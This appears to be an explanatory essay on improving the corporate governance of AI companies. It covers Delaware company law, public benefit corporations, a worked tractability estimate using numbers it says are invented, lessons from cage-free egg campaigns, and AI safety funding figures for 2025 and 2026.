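# Tractable ways to improve the long-term corporate governance of AI

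## How AI companies are governed and why some argue for acting on it

Corporate governance covers how people manage, operate, regulate and finance a company, including who can overrule whom. In a company that builds AI, it determines who can approve or stop the release of a new system, and how much the company's leaders hear about the system's dangers. A few executives and directors hold most of these powers. For people outside management, such as employees, shareholders, researchers, donors and campaigners, the practical question is how they can change the company's behavior.

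In a 2021 post, *The case for long-term corporate governance of AI*, Seth Baum and Jonas Schuett argued that improving the corporate governance of AI was important, that few people concerned with AI's long-term effects were working on it, and that it was tractable, meaning roughly that more effort would bring results. With Peter Cihon, they also wrote *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), a survey of who could do what to improve that governance. Both pieces assume some knowledge of company law.

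### Who decides what in a company

Shareholders generally elect the directors, the directors appoint and remove the chief executive, and the chief executive and other officers run operations. The details vary by jurisdiction. Delaware law matters most here because it governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's business.

Under Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason, though on a board with staggered terms they normally need cause. The board also chooses the chief executive. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, lists hiring and firing executive officers among the board's business decisions, along with long-term plans and strategy. So a shareholder who wants a different chief executive, or a slower release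 schedule, ordinarily has to persuade the board or replace it.

Directors depend on the people they supervise for information. The statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees. The guide adds that directors should read such material critically, but a board cannot act on a failed safety test it never hears about. Much of this arrangement is a default that a company can change in its certificate of incorporation, usually called its charter. The charter can give some of the board's powers to other people or let one group of shareholders choose particular directors.

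Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for the company and its shareholders and not for private gain. It includes a duty of loyalty, which a director breaches by, for example, steering the company into an unfair deal with a business the director owns. It also includes a duty of care, which requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, though Delaware courts generally step in only over gross negligence. Under the "business judgment rule", these courts will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. The rule protects a board whether it releases a risky product or holds it back.

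Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only so far as doing so benefits shareholders financially (Cooley LLP, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction*, 2026). A board that delayed an AI system to protect people outside the company would want to be able to show that the delay served the company's long-run value, for example by avoiding lawsuits or protecting its reputation.

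A company can also separate voting power from investment by issuing classes of shares with different rights. The founders of Alphabet, Google's parent, hold shares with ten votes each, which gives them a majority of the votes without a majority of the stock. Cihon and colleagues report that when investors asked Alphabet for a board committee on societal risk, the attempt failed partly because the founders did not support it. A class of shares can carry the right to elect directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, uses such a share to elect and remove a majority of the board. However, NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive.

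### Companies with a mission in their charter

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC whose stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

The form frees directors from a purely financial aim but gives outsiders very little power to hold them to the other aims. Under Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but only to shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth of stock in a listed company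 if that is less, can sue over a failure to balance the three interests. These two thresholds are far apart for an AI company. OpenAI's business is also a PBC, and 2% of it was worth about $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation given in OpenAI's *Our structure*.

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, but no Delaware court ruled on the fiduciary duties of PBC directors until July 29, 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their studies. The company was short of cash, and its board accepted money from two existing lenders on terms that could raise their ownership from about 25% to about 85%. The price was $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Other shareholders sued, alleging that the committee of directors who approved the deal had not looked hard enough for a better one.

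If MPower had been an ordinary company, the Revlon doctrine would have required directors selling control to try to get shareholders the best value reasonably available. The judge, Nathan Cook, held that this cannot be the aim of PBC directors, who must balance three interests, and dismissed the claims. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the statute protects a balancing decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Cook left open whether courts might still review sales of control by PBCs more strictly than other decisions.

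For an AI company, the ruling means that directors may turn down the highest bidder for the sake of the mission, but it gives nobody a way to make them do so. Cooley points out that MPower's directors won because the plaintiffs never alleged a failure to balance, and the record did not have to show that the directors had weighed the public benefit. Companies have also been able to abandon the PBC form more easily since 2020, when Delaware dropped the supermajority shareholder vote it had required for converting into a PBC or out of one.

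A nonprofit can also control a company outright. A special class of stock lets the OpenAI Foundation appoint every director of OpenAI Group, the for-profit business, and replace them at any time. The foundation held only 26% of the equity when the current structure took effect in October 2025. In an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI promised that the foundation would keep its sole power to appoint directors for as long as it holds the special stock.

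### The argument of Baum and Schuett

Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, and Schuett was then at the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group. They wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. They used "long-term corporate governance of AI" to mean the governance of corporate AI development and deployment that could affect the long-term future, which they took to extend millions or even trillions of years. They were mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, which they thought might arrive within decades, but they also included any nearer-term system with lasting consequences. Their "long-term AI communities" included effective altruists concerned with the far future and professionals working on advanced AI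 and its risks.

In its announcement of the post, GCRI summarized it as saying that the subject is important, that these communities have relatively neglected it, and that there are tractable steps they could take.

Baum and Schuett first supported their claim that AI corporate governance is important with GCRI's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. Of the 72 active AGI projects it identified, 45 were in corporations, 15 in academia, six in nonprofits and three in governments. GCRI acknowledged that its researchers used only public information, so 72 is a lower bound, and that the largest project had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest. Because the count treats all projects equally, it is a poor guide to who leads the field. Stronger support for the claim is that DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft's research arm, all among the largest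 projects, were corporate in whole or in part.

The rest of the case for importance comes from reasoning about scenarios. If a single AI system came to dominate the world, a company would probably have built it, and the outcome might depend on that company's safety and ethical standards. If the industry as a whole shaped the outcome instead, much would depend on whether its values matched the public interest. Baum and Schuett described aligning corporations with the public interest as an alignment problem in its own right. One objection is that governments may take over as the technology matures. Baum and Schuett granted that governments might come to play a larger part, but replied that AI has too much commercial value for companies to drop out, and that regulation also shapes how a company governs itself.

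Their evidence of neglect came from three places. In the research literature, they found plenty on legal liability and plenty of advice from management consultants, but little on long-term AI and nothing foundational on the main questions of AI corporate governance. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a search for "corporate governance" together with AI returned six results, while "public policy" with AI returned 45. Of the six, three concerned the pair's own work, one mentioned corporate governance only to set it aside, and another was an interview with someone who said they knew little about it. Finally, they reviewed the grants on risks from advanced AI made by Open Philanthropy, a large funder in this area, and found none focused on corporate governance.

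Keyword searches are crude, as Baum and Schuett acknowledged, and theirs missed at least one relevant talk. They also acknowledged that staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic worked on governance without publishing the details, so a forum search could not find that work. The grant review is harder to dismiss, because a funder's list of grants records where money went, not just what people chose to write about. All of these figures are for 2021.

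They proposed three steps they considered tractable. The first was to build expertise, partly by having people take governance jobs in AI companies, regulators and the media, and partly by funding universities and nonprofits to hire specialists. The second was to develop new ideas, some adapted from ordinary corporate governance, such as a certification scheme for AGI or research on the merits of unusual company structures, oversight boards, whistleblowing and shareholder activism. The third was to evaluate which of the many options deserved priority. They concluded that corporate governance merited as much attention and investment as public policy received.

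They added the condition that the work should be as free as possible from the bias of corporate financial self-interest. That is hard to reconcile with the advice to take jobs in AI companies, where people learn how decisions are made but also acquire salaries, and often shares, that depend on the company's success. The field was so small that this problem arose immediately. Schuett disclosed a recent internship at DeepMind, and Cihon, after drafting the survey, joined GitHub, a subsidiary of Microsoft. Nonprofits can face a similar conflict, since some seek funding from AI companies.

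### Who could act, according to the companion survey

Baum and Schuett recommended starting with the survey by Cihon and colleagues. It covered nine kinds of actor, three inside the company and six outside, and used cases from the preceding few years to show what each could do.

| Actor | Main means of influence | A case from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Policies, review processes, oversight bodies | OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in phases in 2019 |
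| Workers | Design choices, open letters, leaks, walkouts | More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a military drone project in 2018 |
| Investors | Resolutions, replacing directors, selling shares, lawsuits | Amazon shareholders' resolutions on facial recognition failed in 2019 and 2020 |
| Partners and competitors | Contract terms, insurance conditions, example | IBM stopped selling facial recognition to police in 2020, and Amazon and Microsoft followed |
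| Industry consortia | Shared good practice, technical standards | The Partnership on AI advised Salesforce on releasing a language model |
| Nonprofits | Research, advocacy, coalitions | The American Civil Liberties Union campaigned against Amazon's facial recognition sales in 2018 |
| The public | Choice of products, voting, protest | Google stopped offering its Glass headset to general consumers after complaints about privacy |
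| The media | Investigation and publicity | Gizmodo revealed Google's drone project from a leak |
| Governments | Binding rules, liability, taxes, purchasing | San Francisco and Boston banned police use of facial recognition |

The employee campaign against Project Maven, the drone project, is the clearest success in the survey. Google was helping the US Department of Defense to classify drone video. Someone, probably an employee, told Gizmodo about the project. After the employees' letter followed, management announced that Google would leave the project and publish principles for future defense work. Similar campaigns by employees at other companies failed that year. Microsoft kept bidding for a military cloud contract despite an open letter, and about 6,000 Amazon employees failed to stop the company from supplying AI for oil extraction.

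Facial recognition shows how hard it can be to tell which action changed a company's behavior. The American Civil Liberties Union reported that its 2018 campaign against Amazon had failed. Two years later, amid the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped selling the technology to police. Cihon and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have laid the groundwork for this decision. They also say that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft might each have changed course without the others' example.

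The survey does not rank these options. It describes its cases as to some extent a convenience sample, concentrated on large companies in the United States and Europe, and leaves evaluating the opportunities to future research. GCRI's summary adds that some opportunities clearly matter more than others and that management can often be especially influential. That is discouraging for people outside management, who have to work through others.

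The 2021 post therefore asserts tractability more than it shows it. Expertise, ideas and priorities are inputs to an effort to change companies, but Baum and Schuett did not estimate how much change a given amount of any of them would produce. Their argument for tractability also cited no company that had changed its conduct because of such work. The survey includes such companies, but mostly without the resources the effort required or any test of whether the change lasted.

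## How to judge whether an action is tractable

Baum and Schuett left ranking the options to later work. Ranking them requires estimating what each option achieves for its cost. Effective altruists usually start from a framework for comparing whole problems, such as malaria and factory farming. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, created it, and 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, turned it into a formula.

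### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the value of an extra dollar, or an extra year of someone's work, is the product of three ratios:

- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

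Multiplying the three factors cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", which leaves good done per extra dollar. Suppose people spend $10 million a year on a problem, so an extra $100,000 is a 1% increase. If that increase solves 0.1% of the problem, and solving 1% does 50 units of good, the extra $100,000 does 5 units of good.

The units cancel only if the problem has the same boundaries in all three ratios. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so someone can improve a favorite cause's score by defining it more narrowly. For AI corporate governance, it is also unclear whose work to count, because AI companies already employ lawyers, risk managers and auditors whose work affects it. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the effort of people who are deliberately trying to solve the problem. It accounts for other people's work by lowering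 the tractability score, since extra effort solves less where others have already tried the promising approaches.

Tractability is the percentage of a problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. It is close to what economists call an elasticity, except that a true elasticity would use the percentage growth in progress so far instead of a percentage of the whole problem. If S(R) is the share of the problem that resources R solve, and S′(R) is the extra share that one more dollar solves, then tractability is R × S′(R), neglectedness is 1/R, and their product is S′(R). In practice, 80,000 Hours uses a rougher version, the share of the remaining problem that people would solve if they doubled their effort, on a scale from 0.01% to 100%. It considers tractability the hardest of the three factors to score because doing so requires predicting the future.

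### Logarithmic returns

80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of resources adds about the same amount of progress. Going from $10 million to $20 million would then achieve only about as much as going from $1 million to $2 million. If S is progress and R is resources, then S(R) = a + b ln R, and the marginal return is S′(R) = b/R. Tractability is b, which doesn't depend on how much people have already spent. Past spending lowers the marginal return only through neglectedness, which is 1/R.

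Owen Cotton-Barratt, at Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, gave a reason to expect this pattern in any area with many different problems, such as lobbying for a range of related policy changes. Suppose that problems take between $10,000 and $10 million of work to solve, with about as many in each tenfold band of difficulty, and that hard problems are worth no more than easy ones. Solving all the problems in one band then costs about ten times as much as solving those in the band below and does about as much good. People who start with the easiest problems therefore make equal progress with each tenfold increase in spending. Cotton-Barratt found a similar pattern when people choose the problems with the best ratio of benefit to cost. If they work on every problem at once, returns fall a little more slowly.

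Some data fit logarithmic returns. The number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year stayed roughly level while research spending grew exponentially, although other causes may have contributed. The pattern is less reliable when a field is very new or nearly finished. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors rose with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. A square root flattens more slowly, so extra people in a field as new as AI corporate governance was in 2021 may have added more than a logarithm would imply. The pattern also fails if one problem matters far more than the rest, as it might if a single company led the industry.

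Some effective altruists infer from logarithmic returns that most problems differ in tractability by a factor of less than about 100. Suppose that doubling the resources spent on a problem would solve 10% of it, on average. If another problem were ten times as tractable, one doubling would solve it completely, and people seldom leave such an important and easy problem unsolved. If it were a tenth as tractable, solving 10% of it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, and few solvable problems are that hard. Most problems should therefore fall within this 100-fold range.

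This argument holds only if returns are logarithmic, the problem can be solved, someone knows where to start, and small amounts of money do some good. Spending $2 million instead of $1 million on the whole world's supply of COVID vaccines would have achieved almost nothing, and paying half the cost of a lawsuit does not produce half a ruling. Even where the argument holds, it applies to whole problems rather than individual actions. Two actions on the same problem can differ in tractability by much more than a factor of 100, because one of them may have no chance of changing any company.

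### From a problem to a single action

To estimate how tractable a governance action is, one can multiply four quantities that follow the steps by which it would change a company: the chance that the work produces a sound proposal, the chance that a company then adopts it because of the action, the chance that the change survives until it matters, and the reduction in risk if it binds the company. One can then subtract the expected harm from the action backfiring and divide the result by the cost.

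The adoption factor counts only the increase in probability that the action causes. If a company had a 30% chance of hiring outside auditors anyway, and a campaign raises this to 40%, the campaign's adoption factor is 0.1. Using 0.4 would also credit the campaign with the 30% chance that existed without it.

Survival matters because a company that adopts a rule can usually drop it. If h is the chance each year that the company removes the rule or leaves it ineffective, the chance that the rule is still in force after t years is (1 − h)^t. After five years, this is 33% if the yearly chance of removal is 20%, and 59% if it is 10%. These figures suit a rule that matters at one moment, such as a decision in the fifth year on whether to release a dangerous system. If a rule does some good every year, its expected benefit depends on the sum of its chances of being in force each year. With a 20%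 yearly chance of removal, such a rule would be expected to do about 54% as much good over five years as a permanent one.

Assuming the same chance of removal every year is a simplification, because a takeover, a new chief executive or a rival's breakthrough can concentrate the risk in one year. That may also be the year when the rule would stop something profitable, and the company therefore has most to gain from removing it. An estimate based on the average removal rate in quiet years will then overstate the rule's chance of surviving.

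### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a donor is choosing between research on how to audit AI companies and a public campaign to change one company's charter. Every input in the table is made up. The campaign already has its demand, so a single figure covers its chance of success. "Risk" means the company's contribution to the chance of a catastrophe, and the reductions are percentages of that risk.

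| | Audit research | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Chance of a sound proposal | 0.5 | – |
| Chance of adoption because of the action | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Chance of surviving five years | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Risk reduction if it binds | 1% | 2% |
| Expected risk reduction | 0.0165% | 0.177% |
| Expected risk reduction per $1 million | 0.033% | 0.089% |

The campaign is about 2.7 times as cost-effective. It costs four times as much, but its hypothetical effect is twice as large and would probably last longer, because a charter is harder to change than an audit policy.

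If the campaign also has a 5% chance of provoking a backlash, in which the company cuts off outside critics and its risk rises by 2%, the expected harm is 0.1%. That leaves a net risk reduction of 0.077%, or 0.039% per $1 million. The campaign is then about 1.2 times as cost-effective as the other option, down from 2.7 times. The two options are equal at a 5.6% chance of backlash, and few people could confidently distinguish a 5% chance from a 6% chance.

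The survival figure matters almost as much. If the audit policy also faced only a 10% yearly chance of removal, the research would achieve 0.059% per $1 million. That is more than the campaign would achieve with the backlash, but less than it would achieve without the backlash.

### What campaigns for farm animals achieved

Track records can replace some of the guesswork. Animal welfare groups have spent two decades pressing food companies to change what they buy, mostly by asking them to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Animal Charity Evaluators' evidence review, *Better for Animals* (2025), counted more than 2,750 cage-free pledges worldwide, of which companies had carried out about 1,400.

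It is harder to show that the campaigns caused the pledges. *Tactics In Practice* (2026), by Faunalytics, a research group for animal advocates, describes evidence Founders Pledge gathered in 2018. Many large companies made pledges right after a campaign targeted them, some announced theirs jointly with the campaigners, and pledges dried up when campaigning paused. A later study of 44 countries over 13 years linked each new pledge to a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living cage-free, after allowing for changes in the law. Faunalytics finds the case studies persuasive but not conclusive, since consumer demand and wider industry trends could explain part of the change.

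Companies kept the early cage-free pledges better than the later ones. By July 2025 they had fulfilled 92% of those due by the end of 2024, according to Betts, who used the annual count by the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups. More than 1,000 others, about 40% of all cage-free pledges, fell due in 2025. By February 2026 companies had fulfilled 64% of all pledges due by the end of 2025, according to Faunalytics. The 92% figure would have been a poor forecast of the next year's results. Counting pledges can also mislead if the biggest egg buyers are the slowest to act. In the US, 46% of the flock was cage-free, up from 6% in 2015, but one researcher had estimated that meeting the pledges would take 75%.

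The Better Chicken Commitment, a pledge about chickens raised for meat, has fared far worse. It has five requirements, including more space, slower-growing breeds and outside verification. Companies had fulfilled 6% of those due by the end of 2025, and 76% of companies with such deadlines had published nothing about their progress.

The best-known estimate of what the money achieved is Saulius Šimčikas's *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar spent* (Rethink Priorities, 2019). It covers pledges that charities won between 2005 and 2018 at a total cost of $54 million to $120 million, and its steps are much the same as in the audit example. Šimčikas estimated how many birds the pledges covered and subtracted the 79 to 180 million hens that would have been cage-free anyway. He then multiplied by the share of pledges he expected companies to honor and by the number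 of years he expected the change to matter (4 to 36).

Šimčikas forecast that 48% to 84% of the hens would benefit as promised. For meat chickens, his range was 1% to 94%, with an average of 24%. The cage-free result so far falls within his range, but he assumed that advocates would spend little on enforcement, and they have kept up the pressure. Compassion in World Farming, one of the campaign groups, attributes half the cost of a pledge to winning it and half to making sure the company keeps it. If the same were true of the hypothetical AI campaign, and its $2 million covered only winning the pledge, its result per dollar would fall by half.

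His list of ways an animal welfare pledge can lose its effect also helps estimate whether a pledge by an AI company will last. The company may go bankrupt or merge with one that made no pledge. New managers may ignore the pledge or never learn of it, and the company may quietly return to the cheaper product. A law may also come to require what the company pledged, which ends the campaign's separate effect even though the animals keep the benefit.

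### Why AI companies are a harder case

Animal Charity Evaluators expects such campaigns to work best when the demand is simple and easy to audit, when companies compete on reputation, and when the product has no strategic value to the state. It also expects a small group of dominant producers to resist better. AI meets few of the favorable conditions. Nobody can check whether a board would stop a profitable release, whereas an inspector can see whether a barn contains cages. Governance demands usually have several parts, as the Better Chicken Commitment does, so that commitment may be a better guide than the cage-free pledge to whether companies will follow through.

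The cost of giving in to a campaign is also harder for an AI company to estimate than for a food company. US egg producers put the extra cost of cage-free housing at 8% to 19% or more, so a food company can estimate what a pledge will cost and compare that with the cost of bad publicity. An AI company that delays a model may lose customers, researchers and investors to a rival, and cannot easily estimate the most it could lose. A campaign as strong as those that moved food companies should therefore win less from AI companies.

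Because there are only a few leading AI developers, persuading one of them changes a large share of the industry. But it also means there are too few cases to calculate a success rate. Thousands of food companies have faced much the same request, whereas each AI company has its own owners, charter and commercial position. The farm campaigns therefore suggest that AI companies will adopt and follow through on requests less often than food companies did, but they don't show how much less often.

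### How far to trust an estimate

Multiplying guesses compounds their errors. If each of four inputs could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product could easily be nine times too high or too low. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem beats another only when their scores differ by at least four points, a factor of 100 on its scale, and treats a difference of three points or fewer as a close call. The campaign's estimate is 2.7 times that of the audit research, a difference of less than one point, so by that standard the two are too close to call even before accounting for a backlash.

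The arithmetic is still useful for showing which guess most affects the result. In the example, a donor would learn more by asking how companies have reacted to past campaigns than by refining the budget. 80,000 Hours also recommends weighing such numbers alongside other kinds of evidence. It draws on a distinction by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, between "sequence thinking", which follows one chain of reasoning to a single figure, and "cluster thinking", which weighs several separate lines of reasoning and lets none of them dominate. Under cluster thinking, an enormous result from one long chain of guesses counts for little if experienced campaigners, past cases and common sense all contradict it.

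Actions also depend on one another. Josh Balk of the Humane Society of the United States told Rethink Priorities that legislators and companies each want to know what the other is doing, so corporate and legislative campaigns help each other. Animal Charity Evaluators has credited work on a 2008 California ballot measure against cages with leading to McDonald's 2015 cage-free pledge. Because these effects are hard to separate, Šimčikas estimated the results of all charities in all countries together. He left out ballot measures but was unsure whether that was right.

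In the invented example, suppose the campaign demanded audits and had a 15% chance of success if a well-designed audit scheme existed, but only a 5% chance otherwise. The research has a 50% chance of producing such a scheme. If the campaign were going ahead anyway, the research would add 0.059% to the expected risk reduction for $0.5 million, or 0.118% per $1 million. That is about 3.6 times the research's value alone and about 1.3 times the campaign's figure in the table. A donor who credited this gain to both the research and the campaign would be counting it twice.

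Selective memory leads people to overestimate how likely companies are to adopt a change. Campaigners publicize a company's announcement that it has given in, but a private letter that a company ignores leaves no public trace, so anyone who collects cases from news reports will overestimate the success rate. Animal Charity Evaluators notes a related bias in favor of corporate campaigns as a whole, because pledges are easier to count than the results of most other advocacy. Faunalytics proposes a shared database of which companies campaigners targeted, when and how, along with the dates of any pledges. People trying to influence AI companies could keep a similar record, and could write down each attempt and its estimated chance of success before they know the result.

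Long-run effects are the hardest to estimate, because even their direction may be unclear. Animal Charity Evaluators thinks the long-term effects of welfare campaigns are probably good, but accepts that public complacency and good publicity for the meat industry could in principle cancel the gains. With AI, a rule that slows a careful company may similarly help a careless rival, and a reassuring safety policy may persuade legislators that they need not act. There is no track record showing how often either happens.

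One can at least calculate how likely a given harm would have to be to cancel the expected benefit. In the original example, a 9% chance of a backlash that raises risk by 2% would cancel the campaign's benefit. For the audit research, a chance of less than 1% would be enough. Research may be much less likely to provoke a company, but its expected benefit is so small that even an unlikely harm could outweigh it.

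## Funding governance work and building expertise

Audit research, campaigns and lawsuits all need people who understand both company law and advanced AI. Baum and Schuett put building that expertise first among their three steps. Donors can pay for research posts or fellowships, which are short training programs with a mentor. The people they fund go on to jobs in AI companies, regulators, newsrooms and research groups, where some may eventually affect how a company behaves.

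### What a specialist costs

A research post costs roughly $317,000 a year with overheads, judging by Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). Forethought, which studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI, budgeted $4.1 million in 2026 for the equivalent of about 13 full-time staff. Coefficient Giving typically starts new grantees on $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, according to its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. At Forethought's rate, that would fund about two-thirds of a post to six posts.

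The wait for a grant varies a lot. Coefficient Giving aimed to answer short applications within three weeks, and to take up to three more weeks to decide whether to investigate a full proposal. It once approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after the first conversation, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the investor Jaan Tallinn, closed its main 2026 round in April and published its recommendations at the end of September. Recruitment adds some months, so a fair guess is that a new researcher starts six months to a year after the grant application. A one-year grant may be close to ending before that researcher has published anything.

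Fellowships are quicker. Pivotal's London program lasts nine weeks, and *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* names alumni who went on to the research group GovAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, but gives no placement rate.

More evidence is available on ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), one of the best-known fellowships in AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the funder gave $250,000 in 2019 to what was then some students' side project, and that the first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, admits 4% to 7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. At those rates, 40 to 70 of every 1,000 applicants get in and at least 32 to 56 end up in the field, so far more are lost at admission than afterward.

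That record is impressive, but it is weak evidence about corporate governance. MATS began as a way to prepare software engineers for AI safety careers, and the 80% figure covers all kinds of safety jobs. People who can get into such a selective program might have found these jobs without it.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a fellowship costs $60,000 per fellow and places 80% of them, or $75,000 per placement. If half of those placed would have entered the field anyway, each additional worker costs $150,000. If only one in 20 of those additional workers goes into corporate governance, each additional governance specialist costs $3 million, enough to employ one directly for more than nine years at Forethought's rate. The other 19 may do excellent work elsewhere, but a donor who cares mainly about how AI companies are run would do better to fund a program that recruits corporate lawyers, auditors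 or people with boardroom experience, or to pay for a governance post directly.

Mid-career lawyers and auditors may need support to change fields. Coefficient used to fund such moves itself, but in September 2026 it handed that program to BlueDot Impact, a training nonprofit. AI companies fund outside researchers too. OpenAI's new fellowship prioritizes research on overseeing AI agents and on severe misuse, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026). Those priorities concern what models do, so the fellowship would be an odd fit for someone who wanted to study who controls OpenAI.

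Higher pay elsewhere later draws people away. Some of Coefficient's job candidates are weighing grantmaking against safety work at large AI companies, where they could earn millions of dollars a year, and Coefficient does not intend to match that. Others move between nonprofits, which is no loss to the field.

### The 2021 test of neglect, repeated

In 2021, Baum and Schuett found no Coefficient grant focused on corporate governance. The funder's later request for proposals covered part of the subject. It listed "frontier company policy" as one of six areas, with examples such as model evaluations, incident reporting and third-party audits. Another area, law, covered questions such as liability and antitrust. None of the examples in either area concerned boards, charters, share structures or shareholders' rights. So money is now available for work on what AI companies should do, but there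 is much less sign of funding for work on who should have the power to enforce it.

Counting grants by title can't show how much less funding goes to corporate governance. Coefficient gave the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, $11.5 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. The grant description mentions AI policy and standards, computing power and international governance. Because the money is for general support, the institute could spend some of it on corporate governance without any grant title showing it.

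Coefficient's public database is also incomplete. It lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million in 2025 from the main AI fund, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for funding projects, found that it omits several recent grants. These include Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization. Manifund compiled estimates for 13 funders as of November 1, 2026. Six of the largest appear here.

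| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Staff on AI safety | Interest in how AI companies are run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 | Company policy was one of six areas in its governance call |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 3 | Independent evaluation of models |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 | Supports 18 organizations through a frontier AI fund |
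| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 | AI governance program with one grants director |
| Astralis Foundation | No estimate | $100 million | 12 | Exploring work on oversight of AI companies |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 | Prize of $5–20 million for supervised inspections between AI companies |

The estimates for all 13 funders add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Manifund warns that many of them are best guesses and that some money is counted twice, when one funder gives through another. Even so, AI safety as a whole is far less neglected than it was. If returns are logarithmic, tripling the funding in one year cuts the value of an extra dollar to about a third. The totals don't show how much went to corporate governance, which may not have shared in the growth.

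Coefficient's share of the total fell from roughly 72% to 54% between the two years. A subject that Coefficient overlooks has a better chance of being funded than in 2021, but there are still few other funders.

### People are now scarcer than money

Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on its impact and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It expects to give about $13 million in 2026 for each of its staff working on AI safety. At the OpenAI Foundation, the figure is about $83 million for each publicly named member of the team that makes AI safety grants. Grantmakers with so few staff will tend to favor large grants to groups they already know, which disadvantages a small field with few established groups.

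If corporate governance received 1% of the 2026 total, the money would cover nearly 60 posts at Forethought's rate. Probably fewer than 60 people with a good grasp of both company law and advanced AI are looking for such jobs. The shortage of people therefore seems worse than the shortage of money for work on AI companies, although Coefficient said in March 2026 that funding still fell well short of the opportunities across all its areas, which include global health.

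Governance researchers also lack access to companies' internal records, which donors cannot buy for them. Much governance research doesn't need it, because charters, statutes and securities filings are public. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should add to what is public. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley quoted by Boston 25 News, expects it to bring out a lot more information, partly because investors will ask questions. But anyone who wants to know whether a board would really stop a profitable release needs to see minutes and internal risk reports. Access is the scarcest input for that research, and hiring more outside researchers would achieve little without it.

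### The OpenAI Foundation as a grantmaker

The largest new source of money is the foundation that controls OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. At the end of 2025, the foundation held OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of any other US charity. It started that year with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million during the year.

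In March 2026, Bret Taylor, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's board, pledged at least $1 billion over the following year for life sciences, jobs, community programs and "AI resilience", the foundation's name for helping society withstand the risks of AI (Taylor 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). The pledge equals about 0.6% of the foundation's holdings but is far more than the $7.6 million in grants it made in 2024, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. By early December 2026, the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of it, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

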